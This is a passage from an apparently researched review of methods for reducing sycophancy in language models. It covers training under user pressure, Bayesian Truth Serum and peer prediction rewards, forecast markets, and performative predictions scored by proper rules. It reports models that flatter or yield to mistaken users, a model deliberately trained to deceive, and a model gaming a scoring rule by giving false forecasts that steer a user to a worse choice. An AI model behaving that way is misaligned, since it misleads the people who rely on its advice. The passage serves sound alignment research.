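Multiplying these rates shows that thinking made the model much firmer overall by improving its reasoning. Cases in which both the reasoning and the answer went wrong fell from about 26% of questions to 6%. But thinking did not reduce the kind of compliance in which only the answer went wrong, which went from about 4% to 6%.

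Written reasoning is imperfect evidence of what a model believes, as Sarfati and colleagues show, so Li and colleagues also examined the model's next-token probabilities. In 84% of the cases where correct reasoning preceded a wrong answer, the correct option was still the most likely one immediately before the model answered.

Shapira, Cheng and Orgad concluded that much factual sycophancy is an error of belief, in which the model gives a claim too much weight as evidence. Better forecasting might well reduce that kind of sycophancy. But to discourage mere compliance, the reward has to apply to what the model tells the user after the user objects.

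### Putting user pressure into training

Several remedies do this by including mistaken or insistent users in the training prompts. Mohsin and Fox's five-part reward is the most detailed. They built 800 groups of prompts, each with a question and two opposing sets of evidence. In one group, the question is whether governments should introduce a universal basic income. The user always supports it, speaking as a student, an experienced economist or a Nobel laureate, while the evidence in the prompt may be for or against it.

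The reward pays the model for:

- staying close to the answer it gave when the prompt had the same evidence but no user opinion
- following the evidence in the prompt
- taking the side of that evidence when it contradicts the user
- avoiding vague hedging and endorsement of the user's opinion
- being correct, on mathematics and physics questions

Another model scores responses by checking whether one text supports or contradicts another. Even the correctness term compares the response with the answer that the model being trained gives to a version of the prompt without pressure, so no part of the reward depends on a recorded outcome.

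The researchers tested five models on prompts based on those of Sharma and colleagues, which apply forms of pressure that the training did not include. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a wrong answer suggested in the prompt | 69–80% | 53–64% |
| Drops its answer after "Are you sure?" | 0–6% | 0–2% |
| Extra praise when the user claims the work | 0.5–11 points | −2 to 5 points |

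The main result, in the first row, is a consistent drop of 16–17 points across all five models, though each still repeated the suggested mistake more than half the time. The second row is not very informative because the rates were already close to zero. Those low rates are puzzling because Mohsin and Fox report that Llama 3.1 8B never backed down on 200 questions, while Yao and colleagues found that every released assistant they tested, including this one, backed down fairly often.

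Training did not reduce sycophancy when the model needed to challenge the user's framing or moral judgment. It also made no real difference on opinion questions when the user had invested years in a position. The restaurant owner's requests for comments will probably involve both situations.

An intermediate stage of the same experiment is especially relevant to premise 5, because training on sound answers to neutral prompts made one model less likely to keep its position under pressure. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned each model on its own evidence-based answers to prompts without pressure. Llama 3.1 8B had originally kept its position on factual questions 95% of the time when a supposed laureate gave an opinion, which the evidence in the prompt sometimes supported and sometimes contradicted. After the fine-tuning, the figure fell to 81%. Reinforcement learning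 with pressure in the prompts then raised it to 97%.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) keeps a reward that favours agreement but tells the model how flawed that reward is. In the test, Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether a user's proposed answer to a one-digit sum was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned 1 point. Accepting it earned s points, where s represents how suggestible the evaluator is and varied from 0.5 to 1.5 during training.

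If all values of s, the evaluator's suggestibility, are equally likely, accepting a wrong answer earns 1 point on average, the same as correcting it. Accepting a right answer earns at least 1 point, and rejecting it earns nothing. A model that isn't given s therefore loses nothing by always agreeing. If the prompt states s, the model can earn more by correcting the user whenever s is below 1. The test prompt described an evaluator with no suggestibility, a level that did not appear in training.

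With accurate labels, the model accepted wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% without labels and 47.6% with random ones. The model learned to use the label in six of the nine training runs and remained sycophantic in the other three. Harris and colleagues present the experiment as a small proof of concept, and its one-digit sums are very different from business advice.

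The experiment also shows that models can learn separate habits for different evaluators. The successful models accepted more wrong answers when the label described a more suggestible evaluator. The sums were no harder, so the models were responding to the evaluator described. A model trained with both scoring and approval could treat an ordinary chat as a sign that a suggestible evaluator is present.

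A simpler remedy is to fine-tune a model on synthetic examples of the behaviour a developer wants. *Not One Belief* credits Wei and colleagues with reducing sycophancy this way, though Mohsin and Fox say the improvement transfers poorly to other forms of pressure.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) reports that training models to keep a correct answer when the user pushed back made them yield less, but could also make them less responsive to evidence. The training used pairs of better and worse responses built from each model's own behaviour. Adding pairs that taught models to change a wrong answer when they received real evidence only partly solved the problem. All four models still had at least one dataset on which the two abilities did not improve together, and Qwen3 had three.

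### Whether the pressure or the scoring rule matters more

So far, the evidence favours training on prompts in which mistaken users pressure the assistant. Mohsin and Fox, using a reward, and Harris and colleagues, using labels, both trained on such prompts and reduced agreement with mistaken users. Neither used a proper score. Rewards for correct answers did not reliably reduce agreement, and fine-tuning on answers given without pressure made a model less steady under pressure.

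However, including user pressure in training prompts is not enough to make a model less agreeable. Harris and colleagues' model without labels saw a user's answer in every training prompt and still accepted about half of the wrong ones, because its reward did not favor rejecting them. Ordinary approval training also includes many opinionated users, and the reward determines whether a model learns to correct or please them.

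The reward also determines how far the model should defer, and a proper score has an advantage here. The first term in Mohsin and Fox's reward favors answering as if the laureate had not spoken, even if such laureates are usually right. A proper score would reward the model for deferring to them as far as their record justifies. This could help prevent a loss of responsiveness to evidence like the one reported in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*.

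No experiment here varied the two factors separately. A developer could do so by training four copies of one model on the same questions, one for each combination of training signal (a proper score or a flat penalty for agreement) and prompt type (with or without user opinions). The developer would then test the copies in ordinary conversations that never ask for a probability. Some training prompts should resemble those conversations, with the owner describing the restaurant and arguing back, so that the model can't easily tell when it is being scored.

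## Judgments that no outcome settles, and scoring without outcomes

Even if honesty on scored questions carried over to conversation, a developer would still need enough questions to score. Premise 3 is that enough of what people ask assistants can be resolved, which requires a source, a date and criteria. Many ordinary requests lack at least one of these, for several reasons.

| Kind of question | What the restaurant owner might ask | What prevents a score |
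|---|---|---|
| Resolves soon | Will the council grant my alcohol licence by March 31? | Nothing, once someone names the source |
| Resolves too late | Will this street still support a restaurant in 20 years? | The developer will have retired the model long before |
| Depends on a road not taken | Would I have earned more if I had kept my job? | Only one of the two choices has an outcome |
| Too vague | Is the area up and coming? | Different readings give different answers |
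| Turns on values or private experience | Was it selfish to quit? Will I enjoy the work? | No public record contains the answer |

A developer can get around some of these obstacles. They could replace "up and coming" with whether rents within a kilometre will rise by 10% in two years, although the owner may have wanted to know whether the new neighbours eat out. For a distant outcome, the developer can score predictions of an earlier milestone and hope that it correlates with the outcome.

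Choices between options are harder to handle, because a model can forecast the outcome of each option, but only the forecast for the one the owner chooses can ever be scored. Comparing owners who chose differently doesn't solve this, because they may have differed to begin with. Assigning choices at random would, but few people would agree to that for a decision like leaving their job.

Only the owner can know whether they enjoy the work, but they can report it a year later, and a scoring rule can grade a forecast of that report. The reward would then depend on how well the model predicted the owner's reported feelings, rather than on whether the owner liked the forecast. Some owners won't reply, and others will answer in a way that defends a decision they can't undo. No later report can settle whether quitting was selfish, because the owner's guilt may fade over the year even if it was.

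### One request taken apart

Suppose the owner pastes in a business plan and asks, "Is this good?" A developer could break the request into questions someone can settle.

| Question | What settles it, and when |
|---|---|
| Does the budget leave out a tax or fee that the law requires? | Tax and licensing rules, today |
| Will the building work cost at least 20% more than planned? | The contractors' final invoices, at opening |
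| Will monthly sales average $50,000 in months four to six, as planned? | The owner's accounts, after six months |
| Will the restaurant still be serving customers in a year? | A visit, after a year |

Honest answers to these four questions would help the owner far more than praise, but they don't settle whether the plan is a good one. Suppose success would leave the owner $100,000 better off than keeping the job, and failure would leave them $120,000 worse off. With a 60% chance of success, the average result is a gain of $12,000. If the owner would also lose a family home worth another $100,000 in a failure, the average result is a loss of $28,000. The same forecast therefore supports opposite advice depending on what the owner stands to lose, and neither calculation includes how much they want to run a restaurant.

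The outcomes also depend on more than the plan. A business can survive a poor plan for a year on a rich parent's money, or fail despite a sound one because roadworks close the street. To find out what the plan contributes, we would need to know how the same owner would have done with a different plan, which we also can't observe.

The most useful reply might be advice to open only for dinner. If the owner takes that advice, nobody will learn how the original plan would have turned out, so forecasts about it will go unscored. Someone also has to decide which questions to ask. A model could score perfectly on all four questions without mentioning that the two partners can't stand each other.

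### How many requests have checkable answers

In a sample of about 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, for a piece of work such as an email or a program in 40%, and for neither in 11%. By July 2025, about 24% of messages were requests for specific information, 5% for technical help, and roughly 10% for tutoring or teaching. If most replies to these requests contain a claim that someone could check, a little under 40% of messages are candidates for scoring.

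That estimate is rough because the categories sort messages by topic, not by whether their answers can be checked. It also includes all questions with a correct answer, and most of those concern settled facts rather than future events. In about a quarter of messages, users asked for help with writing, usually with revising their own text, and a model can flatter them when responding without stating anything false.

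Where the bias occurs may matter more than the share of all messages. Anthropic sampled a million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept about 639,000 from unique users, and used a classifier to find those in which people wanted personal guidance. In the results Willison quotes, an automatic judge found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Outcomes rarely settle questions on either subject, so scoring seems to help least where sycophancy is most common.

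In another approach, Anthropic added guidance data to the training of Claude Opus 4.7, which was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in conversations about relationships. Sycophancy also fell on other subjects. The two models may differ in other ways, so the data may not explain the whole change.

### The pull towards what is easy to score

A developer who trains only on resolvable questions gets a biased sample of what people ask, and the selection can be strong. When Chandak and colleagues generated questions from news articles, their first check rejected 60% of them, most often because the article didn't clearly settle the answer. For 40% of the articles, no question passed.

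These questions should have been unusually easy to resolve, since a model wrote them from reports of events and was told to include criteria and a date. An owner asking about a menu makes no effort to include either. But the 60% isn't an estimate of the share of real-life questions that can't be resolved, since some of these questions probably failed only because the model wrote them badly.

People who write forecasting questions are selective too. Chandak and colleagues note that the main platforms overrepresent US politics and that each has its own speciality, such as cryptocurrency prices on Polymarket and sport on Kalshi. A model trained on such questions gets plenty of practice at predicting elections but none at helping people with personal conflicts. If a user asks about a troubled marriage, the model might give a probability of divorce, because that most resembles the answers training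 rewarded.

Selection also distorts how a developer measures progress. Suppose a model endorses mistaken users 40% of the time on every kind of request. Scored training covers 40% of requests, lowers the rate to 10% on those, and changes nothing elsewhere. The overall rate is then 28%, but a developer who tests only on scorable questions will see 10%. If approval rewards raise the rate on the other requests to 50%, the overall rate becomes 34%, but the developer will still see 10%.

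### Scoring an answer against other answers

Economists have studied peer prediction as a way to reward honest answers when nobody can check them. It scores a report against other reports instead of the true answer. The simplest version pays two people when their answers match, which doesn't encourage honesty. For example, a critic who dislikes a fashionable menu would do best to praise it, because the other critic probably will. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) explains that a scheme like this elicits only common knowledge.

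The Bayesian Truth Serum, which Dražen Prelec published in 2004, pays for answers that are more common than people expected. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts what share of the respondents will give each answer. In the version with equal weights, a respondent who gives answer k earns:

score = ln(x_k / ȳ_k) + Σ x_j × ln(y_j / x_j)

Here x_j is the share of respondents who gave answer j, y_j is this respondent's prediction of that share, and ȳ_k is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for answer k (the nth root of the product of n predictions). The first term, the information score, is positive if the answer was more common than the group predicted. The second term, the prediction score, is a log score for predicting the shares of each answer, summed over all possible answers and shifted so that a perfect prediction scores zero and any other scores less.

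Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, give an example that shows how a minority can win. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% of people to agree. The other 20% know that the capital is Harrisburg, and they also know that most people don't, so they predict 80% for yes. The formula gives these scores:

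| | Says yes | Says no |
|---|---|---|
| Share of respondents | 80% | 20% |
| Predicted share saying yes | 95% | 80% |
| Information score | −0.14 | 1.11 |
| Prediction score | −0.14 | 0 |
| Total | −0.28 | 1.11 |

The serum also works for matters of taste, such as whether a menu is good, without anyone having to settle the question. Suppose that either 70% or 30% of diners privately like the menu, and that everyone starts out thinking these equally likely. A diner who likes it takes that as evidence that others do too, and so expects 58% of diners to like it. A diner who dislikes it expects 42%. If everyone else in a large group is honest, a diner who likes the menu can expect an information score of 0.07 for saying so and −0.22 for saying the opposite.

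The argument holds only for a large group whose members start from the same beliefs and update them correctly. It also shows only that answering honestly is best when everyone else does. Other patterns of answering can also sustain themselves, which causes problems when a developer uses the serum as a reward.

### The truth serum as a training reward

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (August 2026), Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy use the serum to train a language model. Each prompt contains a true-or-false question and a user's opinion about it. The model gives 64 responses to each prompt, and these serve as the serum's respondents. Each response contains an answer and a prediction of how many people would answer "true". GRPO uses the serum's score as the reward, which doesn't depend on the correct answer or on what any rater prefers.

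Suppose that 24 of the 64 responses follow the user and 40 do not. If every response predicted an even split, following the user earns an information score of −0.29 and disagreeing earns 0.22. But if every response predicted that only 30% would follow the user, following earns 0.22 and disagreeing earns −0.11. The serum therefore discourages sycophancy only if the predictions account for the sycophancy in the group. The reward for accurate predictions is meant to ensure that they do. The researchers prove that, with a large enough group and accurate predictions, a sycophantic answer earns less on average than an honest one, but they don't prove that training will reduce sycophancy as a result.

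They trained SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, on 800 questions and tested it on another 100, asking each test question with and without the user's opinion. The opinion changed the model's answer 23% of the time before training and 4% after. Accuracy with the opinion present rose from 80% to 93%, while accuracy without it fell by two points. The table compares this reward with several alternatives, in percentage points.

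| Training | Change in answers flipped | Change in accuracy under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Full truth serum | −19 | +13 |
| Information score only | +24 | −29 |
| Prediction score only | −14 | +11 |
| Reward for correct answers | −18 | +17 |
| Fine-tuning on labelled examples | −23 | +22 |

The truth serum reduced flipping about as much as a reward for correct answers did, which is impressive because it never uses those answers. A one-point difference is a single test question. But the fine-tuning method did at least as well with about one-eightieth of the computation, so a developer who has correct answers has little reason to use the serum.

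The other rows are harder to interpret. Without the prediction score, the model ended up giving almost the same answer to everything, which fits the theory. But the prediction score alone worked well even though it doesn't depend on which answer a response gives, and Mytsyk and colleagues can't explain why. One of their guesses is that the prompt discouraged agreement by telling the model it would earn more for answers that were more common than expected.

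The researchers also tried related mechanisms. Peer Truth Serum, which rewards a response for matching another and gives a larger reward if the shared answer is rare, reduced flipping by 15 points. Robust Bayesian Truth Serum has a stronger theoretical guarantee for small groups, but neither of the two versions they tried reduced flipping significantly, and one seemed to increase it. The researchers suspect that the extra reward for rare answers explains the difference, but they acknowledge that the rewards in the two unsuccessful versions were also much noisier, which alone could explain it.

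The result did not carry over well to other models. Flipping rose by one to three points in Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, although these changes could easily be chance and Qwen3 flipped only 10% of the time to begin with. Phi-3 improved by nine points, but only after the researchers used the correct answers to choose which saved version to test. Their usual rule had picked a version that ignored the user because it always gave the same answer. The researchers ran each experiment once, with a single random seed. In a separate test with five rounds of user pressure, all five models held their positions for longer, but a model that never varies its answer would also score well on two of the test's three parts.

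The reward has two flaws that more test questions wouldn't fix. If all 64 responses agree with the user and confidently predict that they will, each gets a reward of zero. Since no response does better than another, training has nothing to reinforce. Training can even push the model toward this state, because for a while the user's answer is more common than the responses predict. The serum also can't distinguish a model that always tells the truth from one that always says the opposite and reverses its predictions to match. Mytsyk and colleagues argue that a model that starts out mostly honest is unlikely to end up always saying the opposite, since every mixture of the two behaviors scores lower.

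The true-or-false questions all had correct answers. The test with repeated pressure also included debate topics with no correct answer, but for those the researchers measured only whether the model kept to its first answer. That doesn't show whether the first answer was an honest or sensible judgment. Both tests also limited the model to two choices, which doesn't suit tasks such as commenting on a business plan.

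### Helping a weaker model predict

A different form of peer prediction can score long answers in ordinary prose. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, have several models answer a question, then use another model, the "expert", to estimate how likely each answer is. An answer earns points if reading it helps the expert predict someone else's answer:

score = ln P(other answer, given this answer) − ln P(other answer)

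If reading the first answer doubles the probability that the expert gives to the second, the first earns 0.69. The method adds these scores over every pair of answers. The idea is that someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess what mistakes others will make, while someone who fails to solve it can't predict the correct solution. As with the truth serum, answering honestly is the best strategy when everyone else is honest, if all participants start from the same beliefs. Qiu and colleagues prove that this still holds approximately when beliefs differ, if the pool of models is large and representative enough.

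They tested the method on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that they had first trained on 50,000 deceptive answers. Without using any correct answers, they scored responses from four copies of the model, one of which was told to deceive, and trained the model to prefer the high-scoring responses. It recovered most of the accuracy it had lost. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet its scores worked better than the direct judgments of a model about 50 times as large. But the same training made little difference to models that hadn't learned to deceive, and an ordinary assistant that sometimes flatters people is more like those models.

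The method also works best on subjects where answers are easiest to check without it. Across topics in mathematics, a model's average score had a correlation of 0.80 with its accuracy. The correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suggest that models may share fewer starting beliefs outside science and mathematics. The restaurant owner's questions about menus, neighbourhoods and selfishness all fall outside those subjects.

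The scores also depend on who else is answering. In one test with four models, deceptive answers earned less than honest ones when only one model was deceptive, but more when two or three were. Using a much smaller expert reduced this problem, though not reliably when three of the four models were deceptive. Agreement bias could cause the same problem without any intent to deceive, because if most answers echo a user's hopes, each one helps predict the others.

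### Forecasts and evidence without an outcome

When a question has a true answer that will arrive too late or never, a developer can still ask for probabilities and score them against something available now. In reciprocal scoring, members of one group score higher the closer their forecasts are to the median forecast of another group, ideally one with a good record. A forecaster who trusts the other group's judgment has a reason to look for the right answer. But one who believes the probability is 60% and expects the other group's median to be 70% does best by reporting 70%. The choice of group also matters, since a panel of the owner's friends would bring back the approval signal.

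Srinivasan and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Karger and colleagues as one of several tests of scoring without outcomes. They describe the results of such tests as mixed and say much depends on details such as whether participants make an effort.

Their own proposal, the self-resolving market, uses the last forecast as the stand-in for the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see every earlier forecast and give their own. After each forecast, the market has a fixed chance of closing. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee, and everyone else earns points for improving on the forecast just before theirs, as judged by the final one:

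payment = r × ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

where q is the forecaster's own probability, q₀ is the previous one and r is the last. Someone who moves the forecast from 50% to 70% earns 0.17 if the market closes at 80%, and loses 0.26 if it closes at 30%. Repeating the previous forecast earns nothing, so a market in which everyone copies pays nobody for it.

The last forecaster has seen all the earlier reports and also has private information, so their forecast should be the best informed. Misleading later forecasters is unprofitable because enough independent information arrives afterwards. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium if all forecasters reason perfectly from the same starting beliefs and their private information is independent once the truth is fixed. They suggest using such markets to forecast the effects of policies and events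 in the distant future, and to decide whether a post is misinformation.

The assumption that forecasters are independent is hard to meet with language models. If the forecasters are 20 copies of one assistant that have all read the owner's hopeful description, the last copy's forecast adds little to the first's. The market also needs a fact to forecast, even if nobody ever observes it, so it can't be used for the question about selfishness.

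*Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) replaces the last forecast with evidence that anyone can inspect. Traders can submit probabilities, pieces of evidence or both. The main example is a market on which of two language models is better at some task, where each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. Once the market has collected a set number of pieces, it draws the result at random, with better odds for options supported by a larger share of the evidence. If one model gets 70 of 100 questions right and the other gets 60, a typical setting gives the first a 73% chance of being declared the winner.

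The random draw limits the benefit of hiding evidence. In this example, withholding one question changes the odds by at most about two percentage points. Hossain and colleagues prove that reporting honest probabilities and all of one's evidence is close to the best strategy, whatever others do. Evidence also earns more when the market is more uncertain.

Such a market could suit some of the owner's harder questions. Traders might submit the accounts of similar restaurants or quotes from suppliers, so the owner would get reasons along with a number. But the tally includes only what people chose to submit. If newspapers write mostly about restaurants that succeed, even an accurate count of articles will be too optimistic. Someone must also check that each item is genuine and relevant. Hossain and colleagues rule out peer prediction for this because the people checking evidence may also be trading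 on the result. They would have a language model check it and let traders stake money to dispute its decisions, which raises the problem of biased resolvers.

### Agreement and truth

All of these methods except evidence markets score reports by how they relate to other reports rather than by whether they are true. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that no such relationship can reliably replace checking, because language models tend to make the same mistakes. They asked five open models questions about facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events, 25 times each, and tried five ways of combining the answers, including majority votes, weighting by confidence, and a relative of the truth serum that chooses whichever answer is more common than predicted. None was consistently more accurate than asking once.

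In one study, when several models got a mathematics problem wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. The models agreed more often than chance even when they picked A, B, C or D after reading a string of random characters, so shared knowledge can't be the whole explanation. They were also better at predicting what other models would say than at telling whether an answer was right.

Other results support this. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) describes groups of models that almost all agreed on a reworded logic puzzle and were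 mostly wrong.

Two of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' tests are weaker evidence than they appear to be. In one, the models had to forecast events without reading any news, so a vote had little information to combine. In the other, the surprise signal usually favored the wrong answer on 35 expert questions, and reversing it gave 80% accuracy. But the individual models averaged only 10–28% on those questions, where random guessing would average 50%, so reversing almost any of their answers would have helped.

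Voting does work in some settings. *Consensus Is All You Need* (2025) reports that a majority vote of four strong models scored 93.3%, compared with 89.4% for the best of them, and that four weaker models gained even more. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) attributes the conflicting results to how much the models' mistakes overlap. The less they overlap, the more voting improves accuracy, because wrong votes are split among different answers while right votes go to the same one. Voting still leaves a "shared-error floor", the chance that every model gives the same wrong answer, which no measure of agreement can detect.

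Rewarding surprisingly common answers instead of agreement can overcome a mistaken majority, as it does in the Philadelphia example. This requires a minority who know the answer and also know that others don't, and Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that groups of language models rarely include such a minority. Qiu and colleagues respond to the problem of mistaken majorities by arguing that their method doesn't simply reward the most common answer. It still worked when the models came from different families, and when honest and deceptive models were equal in number. It can also score long arguments, which a vote can't.

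The objection has less force against using peer prediction to reduce agreement bias, because reducing that bias doesn't require the group to be right. A model that answers correctly when asked neutrally and wrongly when a user objects already has the better answer. Mytsyk and colleagues say their reward pushes a model towards what it believes and would preserve a mistaken belief. A developer who wants only to stop the model from abandoning its beliefs to please people could accept that.

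But pressure from the user can cause the responses to share the same errors. In Mytsyk and colleagues' experiment, all 64 responses come from a prompt containing the same opinion, so a sufficiently persuasive user could sway all of them. A developer could instead compare each answer with responses to a neutral version of the prompt. That would catch the shift, but it would also penalise the model for learning from a user who knows more than it does, because the reward can't distinguish the two cases without an outcome.

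Questions of value may have no correct answer. If 64 responses honestly agree that quitting the job wasn't selfish, the owner learns what one model's training has led it to say about selfishness, and raters' preferences may have shaped that view. Asking a more varied group would bring in a broader range of opinion, but the developer would have to choose the group, and the scoring rule doesn't determine whose opinions should count.

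## Influencing the outcome or its recorded resolution

McCarthy's 1956 paper on paying forecasters rests on the assumption, quoted by Boeken and colleagues, that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast. This assumption is safe for a weather forecaster, who can't affect the weather, but less safe for an assistant, whose forecast may affect whether a restaurant owner gives up the lease or gets a loan.

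Premise 4 is that the model can't easily influence the resolution. A model could influence it by changing what happens to the restaurant or what someone records about it, and the two problems need different remedies.

### When a forecast changes the odds

A performative prediction is a forecast that changes the probability of the event it predicts. Suppose the assistant tells a restaurant owner that the restaurant has probability q of surviving the year, and this changes the real probability to 0.2 + 0.6q. An owner who hears 0% is discouraged and has a 20% chance, while one who hears 100% gets a loan and has an 80% chance. Only a report of 50% is accurate, because 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5.

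| Report | Resulting chance of survival | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 0.20 |
| 25% | 35% | 0.2375 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 65% | 0.2375 |
| 100% | 80% | 0.20 |

The only accurate report, 50%, has the worst expected score because the expected Brier loss includes the event's own uncertainty, which a forecaster normally can't change. Here, reporting 100% instead of 50% adds 0.04 to the loss for inaccuracy but reduces the uncertainty term from 0.25 to 0.16.

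Few forecasts have that much influence, but weaker influence still distorts the report. Suppose 60% is the accurate forecast for a restaurant, and each extra ten points in the report raises the real chance by four points. The best-scoring report is then 80%, which raises the real chance to only 68%. If the accurate forecast is 40%, the best-scoring report is 20%, which lowers the real chance to 32%.

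The direction of the error depends on whether the restaurant's chance of success starts above or below 50%, not on what the owner hopes to hear. Some owners would get what looks like flattery, and others would get needless discouragement that makes failure more likely. Exaggerating reduces the expected loss only slightly, from 0.240 to 0.232. Distinguishing that gain from luck would take thousands of conversations, but a popular assistant has many more than that.

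### Audits and better scoring rules

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, asks whether audits could restore honesty. In one of Chan's models, the event's probability moves a fraction α of the way from its original value p towards the report. An auditor may catch a misreport, and is more likely to do so the further the report is from p. With the Brier score, the best report is:

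p + α(2p − 1) / (k + 2 − 4α)

Here k is the strength of the audit, which combines the chance of being caught with the penalty. The formula applies when the denominator is positive, and the report can't go below 0 or above 1. If the restaurant's accurate forecast is 60% and α is 0.4, the best report is 80% without audits, about 66% when k is 1, and about 62% when k is 4.

Stronger audits reduce the exaggeration but don't eliminate it. Close to the honest report, the expected penalty grows with the square of the exaggeration, while the gain grows in proportion to it, so the gain from a small enough exaggeration exceeds the penalty. The exception is an event with an original probability of exactly 50%. In the first example, any k above 0.4 would make 50% the best report.

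People may also react against a forecast. In Chan's second model, of an election, some of the favourite's supporters stay at home because the forecast is nearly certain of a win, which brings the race closer to even. The best-scoring report is then closer to 50% than the original probability. A developer who doesn't know how users will react can't tell which way to correct the score.

Chan proposes a flat payment with a penalty only for failing an audit, which makes the honest report best. But this assumes that the auditor can tell how far the report is from the original probability, and that probability is what the developer wanted the model to supply. Chan acknowledges this and says it is unclear how to impose an audit cost on an algorithm. A developer could subtract a penalty from the training reward, but if the auditor is a person deciding whether 80% sounds reasonable, the penalty is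 an approval signal.

Another possibility is to find a better scoring rule. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, count a report as honest if it matches the forecaster's belief about the event once the report is known. They prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how reports influence events, the best-scoring report is almost never honest. They also limit how wrong it can be. For a yes-or-no question, their bound amounts to:

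gap between report and real probability ≤ α × |G′(q)| / G″(q)

Every proper score is built from a bowl-shaped curve, G. G′ is the curve's slope, and G″ is how quickly the slope changes. For the Brier score, the right-hand side is α times the distance between the report and 50%. If a ten-point change in the report moves the real probability by at most one point, the best report is never off by more than five points. Weak influence therefore causes limited error, but in 948 randomly generated examples with five possible outcomes, the average error was equivalent to getting two of the five probabilities wrong by about seven points each.

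The formula also suggests that developers can shrink the gap by choosing a curve that bends sharply relative to its slope. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, for yes-or-no questions, an exponential curve can bring the best report as close to honest as the developer likes, provided there is a known limit on the forecast's influence. But the stakes then become very uneven. They compare it to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near 67% and a few cents for accuracy near 50%. A model trained this way might learn very little about the events with low stakes. They prove that every rule with such a guarantee has very uneven stakes.

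For questions with three or more possible outcomes, such as whether the restaurant will close, survive or be sold, no proper scoring rule gives the same guarantee. Some error is unavoidable, and it grows at least in proportion to the forecast's influence.

Even an honest forecast can do harm when several forecasts would each prove accurate. In the paper's example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. Publishing a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would make the chance of a run match it. The Brier score gives 10% and 90% the same expected loss, 0.09. An exponential rule would favour either the lowest or the highest of the three forecasts, depending on which way its curve rises, so it could reward the model for causing a run.

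### Forecasting each choice separately

Sometimes no accurate forecast exists. Boeken and colleagues give the example of policymakers who introduce social distancing whenever a forecast puts the chance of many Covid-19 cases above 50%. If distancing always prevents an outbreak and one always occurs without it, every forecast is wrong. The forecaster can avoid this with a conditional forecast, which gives one probability if policymakers introduce distancing and another if they don't. Both can be correct as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision.

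Scoring conditional forecasts can still reward a misleading report. Suppose the restaurant has a 50% chance of surviving at one site and 25% at another, and the owner will choose the site with the higher forecast. If the model reports both chances honestly, the owner chooses the first site and the model's expected Brier loss is 0.25. If it reports 20% for the first site and 25% for the second, the owner chooses the second and the expected loss is 0.19.

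The model has steered the owner to the worse site because failure there is easier to predict. It is not penalized for its false forecast about the first site, since nobody opens a restaurant there. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary proper scores can't rule out this kind of problem in general, but they describe two ways to avoid it.

One approach is to base most of the reward on how well the decision turns out for the user, with a smaller bonus for accuracy. If the model earns 1 point when the restaurant survives and up to 0.2 for accuracy, honest forecasts earn 0.65 on average and the misleading ones earn 0.41. The bonus must be smaller than the difference in value between the options, so the developer needs a rough estimate of that difference. The developer also has to measure success, and it is easier to check whether the restaurant survived than whether the owner is glad to have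 quit a job. This approach also makes the model's reward depend directly on events, which Bengio's group wants to avoid.

The other is to score the forecast against the frequency of the outcome in repeated cases. With n similar owners who hear the same forecast and make the same choice, the loss is:

(share that survive − forecast)² − share × (1 − share) / (n − 1)

The second term corrects for the gap that chance alone would produce. In the first example, if 100 owners are told their restaurants have a 100% chance of surviving, about 80 restaurants survive and the average loss is 0.04. If they are told 50%, the average loss is zero, so the honest forecast scores better. The developer has to group similar restaurants together, because otherwise a model can get a perfect score by giving every owner the base rate.

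Boeken and colleagues also discuss an older proposal by Chen and colleagues, in which decisions are partly random and the outcomes of unlikely choices count for more. If the owner randomly took the lower-rated site one time in ten, the developer would multiply the model's score by ten in those cases. This would reward the model for forecasting both sites honestly, but few owners would agree to choose a lease partly at random.

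### Past events and live users

No report can change an event that is already over, so the influence α is zero and the ordinary proof that honesty earns the best score applies in full. This is a strong reason to train on past events, besides the time it saves. Some future events are just as safe, such as tomorrow's temperature in Dallas, one of FutureWorld's daily questions.

Learning from live users' outcomes restores the incentive to influence those outcomes. Suppose a developer shows each owner one report, waits a year and rewards the report according to its Brier score. In the first example, reports of 100% would score better than reports of 50%, so training would reinforce the extreme report. The model wouldn't need to plan to influence anyone or understand why confident reports score well.

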